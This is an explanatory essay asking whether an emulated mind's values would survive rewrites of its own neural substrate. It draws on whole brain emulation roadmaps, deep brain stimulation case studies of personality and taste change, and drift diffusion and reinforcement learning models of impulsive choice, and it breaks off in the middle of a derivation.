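# Would values survive when an emulated mind optimizes its own neural substrate?

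## What is an emulated mind, and what would count as its values surviving?

An emulated mind, or upload, is a software model of one particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has built one, but neuroscientists, philosophers and economists have written about the idea for decades, partly because such a mind could open up and change its own circuitry, which no biological person can do. The model neurons and code that carry out its thinking (its substrate) would need a great deal of computing power, so the mind might rewrite them to do the same work in fewer operations, letting it think faster or spend less on computing. But the circuitry it would be trimming is also what makes it care about things. Whether its values would survive depends on what the emulation contains and on what "values" means, since the word covers several things that can change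 separately.

### Scan, model, run

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap, gives the usual description of how to make an emulation. Technicians would scan a brain in detail, build a software model from the scan, and run the model on a computer. With present methods the scan destroys the brain, because the laboratory chemically preserves the tissue after death, cuts it into slices tens of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick, and images each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice and marks the synapses, the junctions where one neuron acts on another. The model has a counterpart for each neuron and synapse, with a rule for how its state changes over time. As it runs, the model receives signals from a real or virtual body and sends commands to that body's muscles.

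Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish this from a simulation, which need only get the outward results right. Write the brain's state at time t as x(t), its inputs as I and its outputs as O. The state changes by some rule f, and the outputs depend on the state through another rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A computer model with state X and rules F and G simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F is also the same as the brain's rule f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of states. No model could strictly meet this standard for long, because brains probably contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny initial differences grow. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors stay smaller than the noise already present in the brain.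 By these definitions, if a rewrite kept an emulation's outputs but replaced f, the result would simulate the earlier emulation but no longer emulate it.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) contrasts an emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might write convincingly in that person's style. But if a friend asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it had none.

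Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail at which a brain could be modelled, from abstract modules of information processing at level 1 to the quantum interactions of molecules at level 11. Level 4 represents neurons that fire and synapses whose state changes. Level 5 adds ion channels, voltages and states of chemical modulation; level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters, the chemicals by which neurons signal; and level 7 adds proteins and the activity of genes. Answers to an informal poll at the workshop centred on levels 4 to 6, though two participants hoped for something simpler and two thought the first emulations might need elements of level 8 or 9. John Fiala, who introduced the hierarchy, thought level 4 was the lowest that could capture what is specific to one person's brain, while others said level 5. This disagreement matters for values because the concentration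 of dopamine, a chemical central to motivation, is modelled explicitly only from level 6 up. A level 4 model would have to build dopamine's effects into the behaviour of its neurons and synapses.

Emulation at any of these levels assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that small-scale events can be summarised without following each one. For example, a programmer can predict what a computer will do from its bits without tracking the electric currents underneath. Turbulent fluids lack this separation, and if brains do too, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

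The roadmap also defines grades of success. The lowest is a bare parts list. Higher grades include a model that behaves like a human in general, then one that resembles a particular brain more than any other and keeps most of its memories and skills. Above these are a model that could fill the person's social role, one with a conscious mind, and one that is a continuation of the original person. The list does not include values by name. One can compare a mind's choices and stated commitments before and after a rewrite whether or not the emulation is conscious.

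### How far emulation has come

The Allen Institute estimates in *How far are we from a human brain simulation* that human emulation is "likely a few decades away". Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to the synapse is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent of the whole. The largest brain map so far, reported in *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026), covers the central nervous system of a male fruit fly, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. A human brain has some 86 billion neurons, about half a million times as many.

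A working model also needs more than a map of the wiring. As the neuroscientist Mineault explained in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the map gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not how strong each synapse is, how long its signal takes, or how each neuron responds electrically. Biologists have known the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, for decades, but attempts to emulate its brain activity have failed, as the MIT doctoral student Davy Deng points out in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* In an interview with MIRI, *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), the neuroscientist Randal Koene made the related complaint that the Oxford work dealt almost entirely with acquiring structure and did not explicitly address how to work out what an unknown component does.

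In March 2026 Eon Systems released a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to groom itself and eats, with a model of about 140,000 neurons steering its body. The company's own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), states that the model largely lacks internal state, learning and hormonal change. It therefore has nothing like a real fly's hunger or satiety to alter its response to the same taste. Those states are roughly where a fly's equivalent of preferences would lie. Mineault wrote in September 2026 that "we have not uploaded flies", and according to Zanichelli and colleagues, most models still leave out neuromodulation, the action of chemicals such as dopamine that change how entire circuits respond.

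Stanford University plans a "digital twin" of the human brain, an AI model trained on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Such imaging cannot pick out single neurons, so the twin would be a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense rather than an emulation.

### Why an emulation could edit itself, and why it would want to

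A biological person can change their own brain only indirectly, through learning and habit, or with drugs, electrodes and surgery that act on many cells at once. In an emulation, the strength of every connection between neurons is a number in a computer's memory. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Hanson (1994) supposed that builders would give uploads the wiring to have their brain state cheaply "read out" and "written in". An upload could then keep backups, travel down a communication line, and make copies of itself. It could also save its state, try an alteration, and go back if the result was bad. Hanson mentioned such reruns from identical starting points as a way for outsiders to reshape an upload's values, and did not recommend them.

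An emulated mind could change its own circuits without understanding them. Hanson compared uploading to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without knowing how the program works. Sandberg and Bostrom count this as an advantage of emulation, since nobody would need to work out how the brain produces intelligence before copying one. It is less of an advantage for a mind about to edit itself, which would have a complete list of its parts but only a partial idea of what most of them were for.

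The motive is mainly economic. In the web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale model needs about 10 exaflops (10^19 arithmetic operations a second) and one to three petabytes of memory. Hanson's working assumption in 1994 was 10^15 instructions a second, some ten thousand times fewer, so both numbers are very uncertain. Whatever the true requirements, an emulation that halved them could use the same hardware to run twice as fast or to run a second copy of itself. Hanson argued that copying would push wages down towards the least that any capable upload would accept, and that a copy that ran out of money would have to leave its brain and body. Under that pressure, a brain that was cheaper to run would be valuable. Some participants in the 2007 workshop expected such savings. They thought early emulations might need very fine detail,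 but mature ones could drop most of it once engineers knew what was safe to leave out.

Such edits would probably reach a person's values, because personality seems to reside in the brain's structure more than in its passing activity. *Structural brain preservation*, a paper on storing brains for future medicine, cites as evidence a surgical procedure in which doctors cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity temporarily stops, with no major effect on long-term memory or personality. When Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists for *What are memories made of?*, 70.5 percent agreed that the pattern and strength of connections are what mainly maintain long-term memories, though they reached no consensus on which features or scales are critical. The survey was about memories, and values may be a harder case. *Everything and More*, an article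 in *The Journal of Philosophy*, grants that a belief may be nothing more than the role it plays in the mind, but finds it much less clear that the same is true of motivation. If that doubt is sound, an upload might get something about wanting wrong from the start, and asking whether values survive later edits assumes that it did not.

### Four things that "values" can mean

Hanson used "values" to mean "all preferences, desires, moral convictions, etc." That definition is convenient for an economist but too coarse here, because these already diverge in ordinary life and rewriting the neural substrate could change one without changing the others.

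Preferences, in the sense of what a person tends to choose, often change. Someone who gets food poisoning from mussels might order the chicken for the next ten years without changing in any other way.

A person's ability to resist urges can fail while their preferences and principles stay the same. For example, a patient father who has slept badly for three nights might shout at his children over a spilt drink, even though he believes shouting is wrong as he does it. He stops shouting at them once he has slept properly.

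Moral commitments can change without a visible change in behavior. A woman who has never eaten meat because she dislikes the taste reads about slaughterhouses and concludes that eating meat is wrong. She still buys the same food, but she would now refuse a steak even if she came to like the taste.

People can lose the sense of being the same person even when their tastes, temper and principles haven't changed. A man who retires after forty years as a ship's engineer, for example, may tell his wife that he doesn't feel like himself. This feeling is also distinct from the philosophical question of whether someone really is the same person. Chalmers (2014) observes in *Mind Uploading* that a molecule-for-molecule twin of himself would share all of his qualities and still not be him. An upload might feel perfectly continuous with its original while philosophers still disputed whether it was the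 same person.

The word "values", without a qualifier, is best used for what a person cares about and would stand by on reflection. This includes moral commitments as well as things like love for a brother or for the sea. It excludes momentary urges and skill at resisting them.

### Three standards for survival

We could say a mind's values survived a rewrite if it makes the same choices as before. We could also say they survived if it has the same values on reflection, when it has time to think and no pressing urges. Or the test could be whether the mind before the rewrite would accept the later one as a fair successor.

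Suppose an emulated man drinks most evenings and wishes he didn't. He is also close to his brother. A rewrite meant only to save computation happens to weaken the craving, and he stops drinking. If we judge by his choices, something was lost, because they have changed. On reflection, though, he still values the same things, since he wanted to be sober all along, and his earlier self would have been delighted. Now suppose the rewrite also dulled the pleasure he takes in his brother's company. He visits as often as ever and sincerely says that his brother comes first. His conduct towards his brother and his considered priorities are unchanged, but his earlier self might well refuse the rewrite if he could watch one of those visits.

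Whether an emulation makes the same choices as the original is the easiest standard to test, but it is the weakest evidence that what produces those choices is the same. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) joined a model of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body. They randomly assigned signals from the fly's joints to the worm's sensory neurons, and trained a separate network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated fly walked much like a real one. They note that the worm's wiring contributed nothing specific to this, since a randomly connected network would have worked equally well. A person's choices cover a wider range of behaviour than walking, so a match across a long and varied record of them would be stronger evidence. But the match would still have to hold in situations that nobody had thought to test.

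What a mind endorses on reflection comes closest to what people mean by its values, but the mind doing the reflecting has just been rewritten. Asking whether the earlier self would accept the change avoids that problem. However, people's values change through argument, parenthood and grief, and a narrow-minded twenty-year-old might reject the wiser person they become at fifty, so the earlier self's refusal does not prove that the change was for the worse. It does distinguish the case that most worries writers on the subject, value drift, which is gradual change in a mind's values that its earlier self did not choose and might reject.

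### The reward circuit, the frontal lobes and the patients

Values depend on many parts of the brain, some more than others. Small groups of neurons deep in the midbrain release dopamine into the striatum, which helps select actions, and into the frontal lobes. These neurons fire in bursts when something turns out better than expected and fall quiet when it turns out worse, and the brain learns from these signals what is worth pursuing. The nucleus accumbens, in the lower front part of the striatum, is central to reward and motivation. Much of the weighing of options and restraining of impulses happens in the frontal lobes, behind the forehead. Their lower middle part, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), helps compare options and make social and moral judgements, while areas further out to the side help keep rules and plans in mind. The subthalamic nucleus (STN), a structure about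 the size of a lentil, helps delay action while the options are still in conflict.

Doctors have reasons to interfere with nearly all of these. In Parkinson's disease, dopamine neurons in the midbrain die, so neurologists prescribe dopamine agonists, drugs that activate dopamine receptors. They also treat the disease with deep brain stimulation (DBS), in which implanted electrodes send electrical pulses to a small region, often the STN. Psychiatrists have tried DBS of the nucleus accumbens for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. Strokes, tumours and injuries sometimes destroy part of the vmPFC and spare most of the rest.

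These patients are the best evidence available, since there is no emulated person to examine and a laboratory rat cannot report whether it stands by its choices. In each patient, something altered a particular circuit while most of the brain stayed in place, which is roughly what a rewrite would do. The patients can take decision tests, explain what they care about, and compare themselves with who they were, and their families can say whether they agree. But many of the patients have a disease that itself affects the mind, and a drug acts on every receptor it fits. Strokes also damage the brain without any safeguard for behaviour, whereas someone rewriting an emulation for efficiency would try to keep its behaviour the same. With stimulation, a doctor can switch off the current and see whether the old preferences return, much as one could restore an emulation from a saved backup.

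## Does brain stimulation change what people like and who they are?

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons pass a thin electrode through the skull, usually one on each side, until its tip reaches the chosen spot in the brain. A cable under the skin connects it to a battery-powered pulse generator, normally below the collarbone. A clinician can then adjust the stimulation without operating on the brain again.

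The electrode has several metal contacts near its tip. The clinician can move the electric field up or down by a few millimetres by choosing which contacts carry current. The voltage determines how far the field reaches into the tissue. Pulse width is the length of each pulse, often less than a ten-thousandth of a second, and frequency is the number of pulses per second, often well over a hundred. Clinicians find a good combination of settings largely by trial and error.

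Nobody is certain how the pulses work. Researchers used to think that stimulation silenced the target, like a reversible lesion. *Deep Brain Stimulation* (Sremic, Krsek and Baticic, 2025) describes newer theories in which the pulses break up abnormal rhythms across loops of connected regions. Long-term stimulation can also change synapses and reorganise neurons, so switching off the current may not return a brain exactly to its state before surgery. The comparison with restoring a saved backup is therefore only approximate.

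Current meant to help with movement can also reach circuits for mood and motivation. *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?* (2021), by Wilt, Merner and colleagues, explains that the brain's movement loop runs alongside separate loops for thinking and emotion, so stimulation may spread from one to the others. This is more likely in the subthalamic nucleus (STN) because it is small. In psychiatric patients, surgeons deliberately target the emotional circuits.

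### The man who took up Johnny Cash

In *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014), psychiatrists in Amsterdam describe an odd change in the tastes of one of their patients, whom they call Mr. B. He had lived with obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years; he feared uncertainty, constantly needed reassurance, and hoarded. He scored 33 out of 40 on a standard symptom scale, which counts as extremely severe, and neither drugs nor psychotherapy had helped enough.

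In December 2006 surgeons implanted an electrode in the nucleus accumbens on each side of his brain. Clinicians settled on 5 volts through two of the four contacts, with 90-microsecond pulses at 185 a second. (The paper gives the pulse length as 90 milliseconds, but 185 pulses of that length would not fit into a second.) Within six weeks his anxiety and obsessions had eased, and he could put off his compulsions for the first time in years. His therapists then added cognitive behavioural therapy. Within six months his score had fallen to 8, in the mild range, and he felt so calm and confident that he had started calling himself "Mr. B. II".

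Music had never mattered much to him. For decades he had listened to Dutch-language songs, the Beatles and his favourite, the Rolling Stones. About half a year after the operation, he heard "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply affected. He bought all of Johnny Cash's CDs and DVDs, and for years he played almost nothing else without tiring of it. He liked the performances from the seventies and eighties best, when Cash's voice was fuller, and he paced the room as he listened, feeling like the hero of a film. But whenever the stimulators ran down or went off by accident, he ignored Cash without realising it and went back to his old favourites.

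Mantione and colleagues take the return of Mr. B.'s old taste as a sign that stimulation directly caused the new one. Mr. B. himself remarked that "it seems as if Johnny Cash goes together with DBS". The researchers are unsure how stimulation had this effect. The accumbens itself may encode which music a person prefers, or the current may have altered how the accumbens and the frontal cortex together process rhythm and pitch, since Cash's beat and low voice gripped Mr. B. They also considered whether Cash had become a new obsession, but they think not, because Mr. B. listened for pleasure, felt no anxiety beforehand, and did not mind being interrupted. Finally, they suggest that Mr. B., newly confident, may have found a singer who suited him.

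This last explanation is hard to rule out. Switching off the current probably brought back some of his anxiety, so his old taste for the Rolling Stones may have returned because his old mood did. The interruptions were also accidents, not planned tests in which neither he nor his doctors knew whether the current was on. His doctors wrote about him because he was unusual, so his case shows that such a change is possible but not how common it is.

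Still, the case is relevant to an emulated mind because the treatment changed the patient's taste in music without anyone intending it, and the symptom scales his doctors used to judge the treatment could not have detected the change. The stimulation also overrode his old preference without erasing it. Rewriting an emulation by deleting connections might well erase a preference, and the emulation could recover it only if it had kept a copy.

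### "More myself"

Few people would count a taste in singers among their values. For *Becoming more oneself?* (2017), de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues interviewed 18 patients with accumbens stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder, including Mr. B., whom they call Adrian. They asked more broadly whether the patients felt, thought or acted differently and whether they had changed as people, and let each patient decide what that meant. Thirteen felt that they had become more themselves, four felt unchanged, and one felt less herself.

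De Haan and colleagues conclude from patients' answers that treatment changed how the patients acted and dealt with other people, while their convictions and moral outlook stayed the same. Lea said that her compulsions used to stand in front of her, and that now she stood in front of them. Peter, who had spent almost all his time on fears of germs and counting rituals, had the same convictions after treatment but found himself accepting invitations on the spot and wondering "Is that me?" Many patients had regained an interest in things, but generally in the same things as before. Even Adrian, the extreme case, had already liked music.

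Janet fits this conclusion less well. After treatment she spoke her mind more and lost friends over it. She could no longer concentrate on a magazine or a book, and felt that she had lost her creativity as a painter. She also took much less interest in the people around her. She had once tried to help everyone, but now she waited to see whether somebody else would. She did not much like this, but she believed it was who she really was, and that her illness had made her adjust too much to others. Whether or not she was right, caring less about other people is a change in values, so the finding that values stayed the same seems to hold for most of these patients but not all.

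Patients felt that some changes were not part of them at all. One woman's sexual desire rose so sharply that it felt to her as if it belonged to someone standing next to her. After her therapist changed the stimulation settings, she felt like herself again in that respect. She was also the patient who felt less like herself overall, because she had become short-tempered and could no longer do several things at once. The only patient who noticed no change was a man whose compulsions had barely responded to treatment. This led de Haan and colleagues to wonder whether stimulation could relieve the disorder at all without changing the patient's personality.

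The figure of 13 out of 18 is not a representative rate, because the researchers picked patients for variety, partly on therapists' recommendations, and met them between six months and seven and a half years after surgery. The treatment also included psychotherapy. It is hard to check whether someone has become "more myself" when the illness began in childhood. Adrian's began at 13, so he had no healthy adult self for comparison, and he took it as a good sign that he had started doing things his father used to do. A healthy emulation that trimmed its circuits to save computation would have no illness to recover from, so it could not explain an unexpected change as the return of an earlier self.

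People treated for depression describe something similar. For *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression*, Thomson, Segrave and colleagues (2023) interviewed six patients and five caregivers before surgery, and all but one of them again nine to eleven months after stimulation began. The electrodes were in the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, a small region close to the accumbens. Before the operation, one patient, Christopher, worried that he might emerge without "the same values". Afterwards he felt he was the man he had been twenty years earlier. His caregiver agreed that he was more like the old Christopher, "just a little bit more self-centred", and blamed the self-centredness on his long illness. Another patient had manic episodes while experimenting with the device, and felt she had acted out of character.

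### The traits patients feared losing

Interviews after treatment depend on patients' memories and on their wish to make sense of what happened. In *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024) partly avoided this problem by recording patients' concerns beforehand. They asked people with Parkinson's disease who were about to have DBS at the Cleveland Clinic to name the three personal characteristics they most feared losing. The most common answers involved positive emotion, such as humour, optimism and friendliness. Others named mental sharpness, integrity or commitment to their families.

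Each patient and a care partner, usually a husband or wife, then separately rated from 0 to 10 how strongly the patient showed each characteristic. They did this before surgery and again 6 and 12 months after it. The researchers approached patients in the order the clinic approved them for surgery, and nearly all of those eligible took part, so the sample was not selected for striking cases. Forty-nine pairs completed the study. Surgeons targeted the STN in nine out of ten patients.

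On average the ratings went up. Merner and colleagues counted a change in a patient's rating as meaningful if it was at least one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary) in the first six months. Of the 147 ratings, three for each of 49 patients, 43 changed that much. Thirty-eight went up, in 23 patients, and five went down, in four patients. The care partners' ratings were similar, with 42 meaningful changes, including five decreases, also in four patients. The changes had no clear link to how much a patient's movement had improved.

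This test is demanding in one way, because patients decided before surgery what would count as a loss. But they gave their ratings after surgery and may have been lenient. Ratings from care partners are less open to this problem, because care partners had not had their brains stimulated. A bigger limitation is that the counts of meaningful change covered only the three chosen characteristics, so they would miss a man who kept his humour, loyalty and quick mind but took up gambling. Patients and care partners also rated how far the patient's thoughts, feelings and actions as a whole had stayed the same since the first symptom of Parkinson's, but a single overall rating cannot show what changed. The threshold of one standard deviation is a statistical convention, and a smaller change might matter a great deal at home.

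There was no control group either, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the stimulation. Changes in medication or relief that the operation was over could also have contributed. Patients themselves are often unsure of the cause. Thomson, Segrave and colleagues (2020) interviewed people with Parkinson's and their caregivers for *‘He’s back so I’m not alone’*. Participants described both good and bad changes in personality, but only some attributed them to the stimulation.

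### Less persistence

*Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* (Pham, Solbakk and colleagues, 2015) reports less welcome changes. The Oslo researchers used standard personality questionnaires to assess 40 patients before STN stimulation and three months into it. Average persistence, the tendency to keep going despite frustration and tiredness, fell from 2.3 to 1.7. Average self-transcendence, which covers spirituality and a sense of connection to something larger, fell from 3.9 to 3.1. Relatives also thought the patients had become more likely to act without thinking ahead, although the patients' own ratings hardly changed. Pham and colleagues interpret these results as a shift towards impulsiveness, which would fit laboratory evidence that STN stimulation makes people choose too hastily.

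The statistical evidence is weaker than this summary suggests. The team made 17 before-and-after comparisons of personality scores without correcting for the number of comparisons. Three looked significant, when about one would be expected to by chance, and none would have survived a strict correction.

A later study at the same hospital makes the fall in persistence harder to dismiss. *Impulsivity in Parkinson’s disease patients treated with subthalamic nucleus deep brain stimulation* (Pham, Skogseid and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores of 47 patients before surgery and a year after it. Persistence again fell by 0.6, from 2.4 to 1.8. Healthy people of similar age averaged 3.1, so these patients had started out low. The fall in self-transcendence was not significant this time, and neither was the change that relatives reported in planning ahead. The patients may have become less impulsive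 again, but Pham and colleagues think it more likely that their families had got used to them.

Neither Oslo study had a control group, and Parkinson's disease gets worse over time whatever the treatment. In *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025) asked 17 patients with DBS, and 15 who instead had a pump delivering the Parkinson's drug levodopa into the intestine, to look back and judge how they had changed. About two-thirds of each group reported becoming less conscientious. Since the pump patients had no electrodes, the electrodes may not have caused the decline in the DBS group. But doctors had not assigned the treatments at random, some patients were recalling changes over several years, and levodopa also affects the brain.

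The results from Cleveland and Oslo are compatible, because someone can be as funny and affectionate as before and still give up sooner on a difficult task. Persistence is closer to a skill for acting on one's values than to the values themselves, though if a father stops finishing the things he starts for his children, they may think he cares less.

### What counts as a change of personality

By the late 2010s, many ethicists wrote as though DBS clearly changed who people are. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen reviewed more than 1,535 articles and argued that this idea had become an "unchallenged narrative" in neuroethics, the branch of ethics concerned with the brain. Papers discussing such changes far outnumbered studies that tested for them. The imbalance persists in *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, a 2025 review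 of the previous ten years. Of the 77 publications it covers, 65 were commentaries, literature reviews and similar papers, ten were interview studies, and two had quantitative data.

Kubu, Ford and colleagues (2019), in *Pragmatism and the importance of interdisciplinary teams in investigating personality changes*, shared this concern and added that the literature could frighten patients without good reason. Kubu and Ford also co-wrote the Cleveland study. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, accepted part of the criticism but thought claims about personality change should be toned down, not dropped. They also argued that the usefulness of a trial design depends partly on how one understands the changes.

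Gilbert and his co-authors ask for replicable evidence that deep brain stimulation (DBS) itself caused an unwanted change. Researchers who look for this usually measure traits, such as extraversion or novelty-seeking. Wilt and colleagues treat traits as one of three layers of personality. The second is a person's goals, values and attitudes, and the third is the story the person tells about their own life. Wilt and colleagues found very little evidence that traits change in Parkinson's patients after DBS, although most of the studies were small and only one was a randomised trial. Few researchers had looked at goals and values, the layer that matters most for an emulated mind. Those few mostly asked whether patients could pursue their goals, and found them better able to work, socialise and enjoy their leisure. This doesn't establish whether the patients still wanted the same things.

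Results are more mixed when researchers ask patients how they see themselves. De Haan and colleagues cite interviews by Schüpbach's team with 29 Parkinson's patients, 19 of whom felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves after surgery. Gilbert had himself published interviews with patients who felt estranged from themselves. A patient could feel this way even if a trait questionnaire detected no change.

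Some clinicians do not count recovery as a change. *Shaping the Future of Psychiatric Neurosurgery*, a 2025 review, holds that transformative changes in personality are rare, and that patients whose symptoms lift regain an identity that the illness had hidden. By that reckoning, most of the patients who felt "more themselves" had not changed. The electrode's location also matters. In the UCSF Decision Lab's *Personality changes in deep brain stimulation*, which discussed Gilbert's review, participants warned against generalising across different uses of DBS and considered whether some brain targets call for more concern than others. The effects of stimulating the accumbens in someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder are weak evidence about the effects of stimulating the STN in someone with Parkinson's.

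De Haan and colleagues review several definitions of personality or identity, which can give different answers about the same patient, such as Adrian. Synofzik and Schlaepfer include movement and sensation in personality, so by their definition Adrian changed, but so would anyone whose tremor stopped. Witt and colleagues count only changes in core attitudes, which many other attitudes depend on, and a fondness for Johnny Cash probably doesn't count. Schechtman asks whether a person can fit the change into a coherent story of their life. Adrian could, since he believed he had become the man he would have been without his illness. Baylis asks whether the person still has a meaningful part in directing their own life. Adrian had a greater part than before, since he estimated that 95 percent of his compulsions had gone.

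His wife saw it differently. She was glad that he suffered less, but felt that "This is not the man I married." He now talked to strangers in the street and did not notice when he was annoying people. With friends, he went on about the latest DBS research and asked little about their lives. De Haan and colleagues object that a theory built on life stories gives no grounds for choosing between his account and hers. They advise clinicians to ask whether a change seems to fit the patient and whether the family agrees, and to consider adjusting the device before expecting everyone to adjust to the change. Adrian tried other settings, but his compulsions came back immediately.

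## How do brain stimulation and dopamine drugs make people impulsive?

Relatives of the Oslo patients thought that stimulation had made them more likely to act without thinking ahead, but a questionnaire cannot show why. Someone might lose money at roulette because they bet before thinking, or because they no longer learn from their losses. Researchers can separate these causes in patients with Parkinson's disease, who usually take dopamine drugs and sometimes also have a stimulator in the subthalamic nucleus (STN), because doctors can briefly withhold either treatment.

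In *Hold your horses*, Frank, Samanta and colleagues (2007) used a game that tests both. Players saw pairs of symbols, picked one from each pair, and found out whether it was right. The feedback was partly random. In the easiest pair, one symbol was right 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, while the other two pairs were split 70/30 and 60/40. After enough practice, players chose between new pairings of the symbols without feedback. The choice between the 80 and 30 percent symbols is easy, but the one between the 80 and 70 percent symbols is harder because both were usually right, and people normally take longer over it.

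Healthy people and Parkinson's patients who had not had surgery slowed down for these hard choices. Patients with STN stimulators also slowed down when the current was off, but they sped up when it was on. Dopamine medication did not affect this haste, but it made patients worse at learning from choices that had turned out badly. Frank and colleagues had predicted both effects with a single computer model of the basal ganglia, a cluster of nuclei deep in the brain that includes the striatum and the STN.

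### Deciding on less evidence

The usual tool for analysing such results is the drift diffusion model. It treats a person who is choosing between two options as keeping a running total of evidence, x, which starts at zero. In each short interval dt the total changes by

dx = v dt + s dW

where dW is random noise and s is the size of that noise. The drift v is the average rate at which evidence builds up for the better option. If x reaches +a first, the person picks the better option, and if noise carries it to −a first, they pick the worse one. The number a is the decision threshold, the amount of evidence the person gathers before committing to a choice. When the options are things a person likes, v depends on how much more they like one than the other.

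The model gives a simple formula for how often the person picks the worse option:

error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2av/s²))

The odds of a right choice are exp(2av/s²) to 1. If a, v and s all equal 1, the odds are about 7.4 to 1, and the person chooses wrongly about 12 percent of the time. If the threshold a falls to 0.5, the odds drop to 2.7 to 1, and errors rise to about 27 percent. The drift v is still 1, so the person prefers the better option as strongly as before but commits too early.

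Halving v and leaving the threshold alone would also produce 27 percent errors, because the formula depends only on the two multiplied together. A tally of someone's choices therefore cannot show whether their preference has weakened or they have stopped waiting. Their timing can. The average decision takes (a/v) × tanh(av/s²), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, and in the original case this comes to 0.76 units of time. With half the threshold it takes 0.23 units, and with half the drift it takes 0.92. (The saving in time also means that an emulated mind looking for economies might be tempted to lower its thresholds.)

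The same formulas explain why it makes sense to slow down for hard choices. When two options are close in value, v is small. If v is 0.5, a person who wants to keep errors at 12 percent has to raise the threshold to 2 and takes four times as long to decide.

Cavanagh, Wiecki and colleagues linked this rise in the threshold to the STN in *Subthalamic nucleus stimulation reverses mediofrontal influence over decision threshold* (2011). They recorded electrical rhythms from the scalp and fitted the drift diffusion model to people's choices. On trials where the options conflicted, the threshold normally rose when rhythms of 4 to 8 cycles a second grew stronger over the middle of the frontal lobes. STN stimulation reversed this relationship, and patients chose impulsively. Recordings from inside the brain also showed more slow activity around the STN during these difficult decisions. They conclude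 that the STN delays a choice until the person can work out the right answer.

The brake seems to depend on a very short period during each decision. *Mechanisms Underlying Decision-Making as Revealed by Deep-Brain Stimulation* (Herz, Little and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which seven patients judged whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right. Half of the dots moved together on easy trials, and only 8 percent did on hard ones. Without stimulation, patients typically took about two-thirds of a second longer on hard trials. In one session, the stimulator turned itself on and off in response to rhythms in the STN, so at any given point after the dots appeared, it was on in some trials and off in others. Stimulation reduced the slowing on hard trials only if it was on between 400 and 500 milliseconds after the dots appeared. In the fitted model, stimulation in this window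 removed the usual rise in threshold and had no clear effect on the drift.

The researchers checked whether the rhythms that triggered the stimulator affected behaviour by themselves. They found the moments in the session without stimulation when the device would have come on, and those moments made no difference to how long patients took. But the overall effect of stimulation was small. It cut the extra time that patients spent on hard trials by about 7 percent on average, and with so few patients, the researchers could not detect any change in accuracy.

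When stimulation does cause mistakes, they tend to be quick ones. In the Simon task, a person might have to press the left button whenever a green circle appears. Some trials are conflicting, because the circle appears on the right and people are inclined to press the button on that side. *Subthalamic control of impulsive actions* (Herz, Frank and colleagues, 2024) reviews three studies that gave this task to patients with STN stimulators. In two of them, stimulation increased errors among the fastest responses to conflicting trials but not among the slower ones. The third had a similar result that was not statistically significant.

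Stimulation does not make people hasty in every situation. Leimbach, Georgiev and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus Does Not Affect the Decrease*, asked 13 patients to predict whether a mouse on a screen would run left or right. The mouse appeared repeatedly, facing the direction it would run in 70 percent of its appearances, and the patients could watch for as long as they liked before answering. Some required the same amount of evidence throughout a trial, while others accepted less and less as it went on. Switching the stimulator on or off did not change this pattern or the patients' speed or accuracy. At the one pace that all participants tried, the patients did about as well as healthy people.

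Leimbach and colleagues point out that earlier experiments involved conflicting options, time pressure or the prospect of a large reward, and that theirs had none of these. With 13 patients, they could also have missed a small effect. If their explanation is correct, though, someone could ask an altered mind a series of calm, untimed questions and find nothing wrong with it.

### Learning too little from losses

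Dopamine drugs seem to act on a different step. Theorists interpret the bursts and pauses in the firing of dopamine neurons as a prediction error, the difference between the reward r that a person received and the value V that they expected. After each outcome the person adjusts the expectation:

new V = V + α(r − V)

Here α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one outcome moves the expectation.

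Take a bet that wins one pound with probability 0.45 and otherwise loses one pound. On average it is worth 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10 pounds, and a person who plays for long enough will come to expect roughly that. Now suppose that the learning rate is α₊ after a win and α₋ after a loss. A win raises V by α₊(1 − V), and a loss lowers it by α₋(1 + V). V settles around the point where these changes balance on average:

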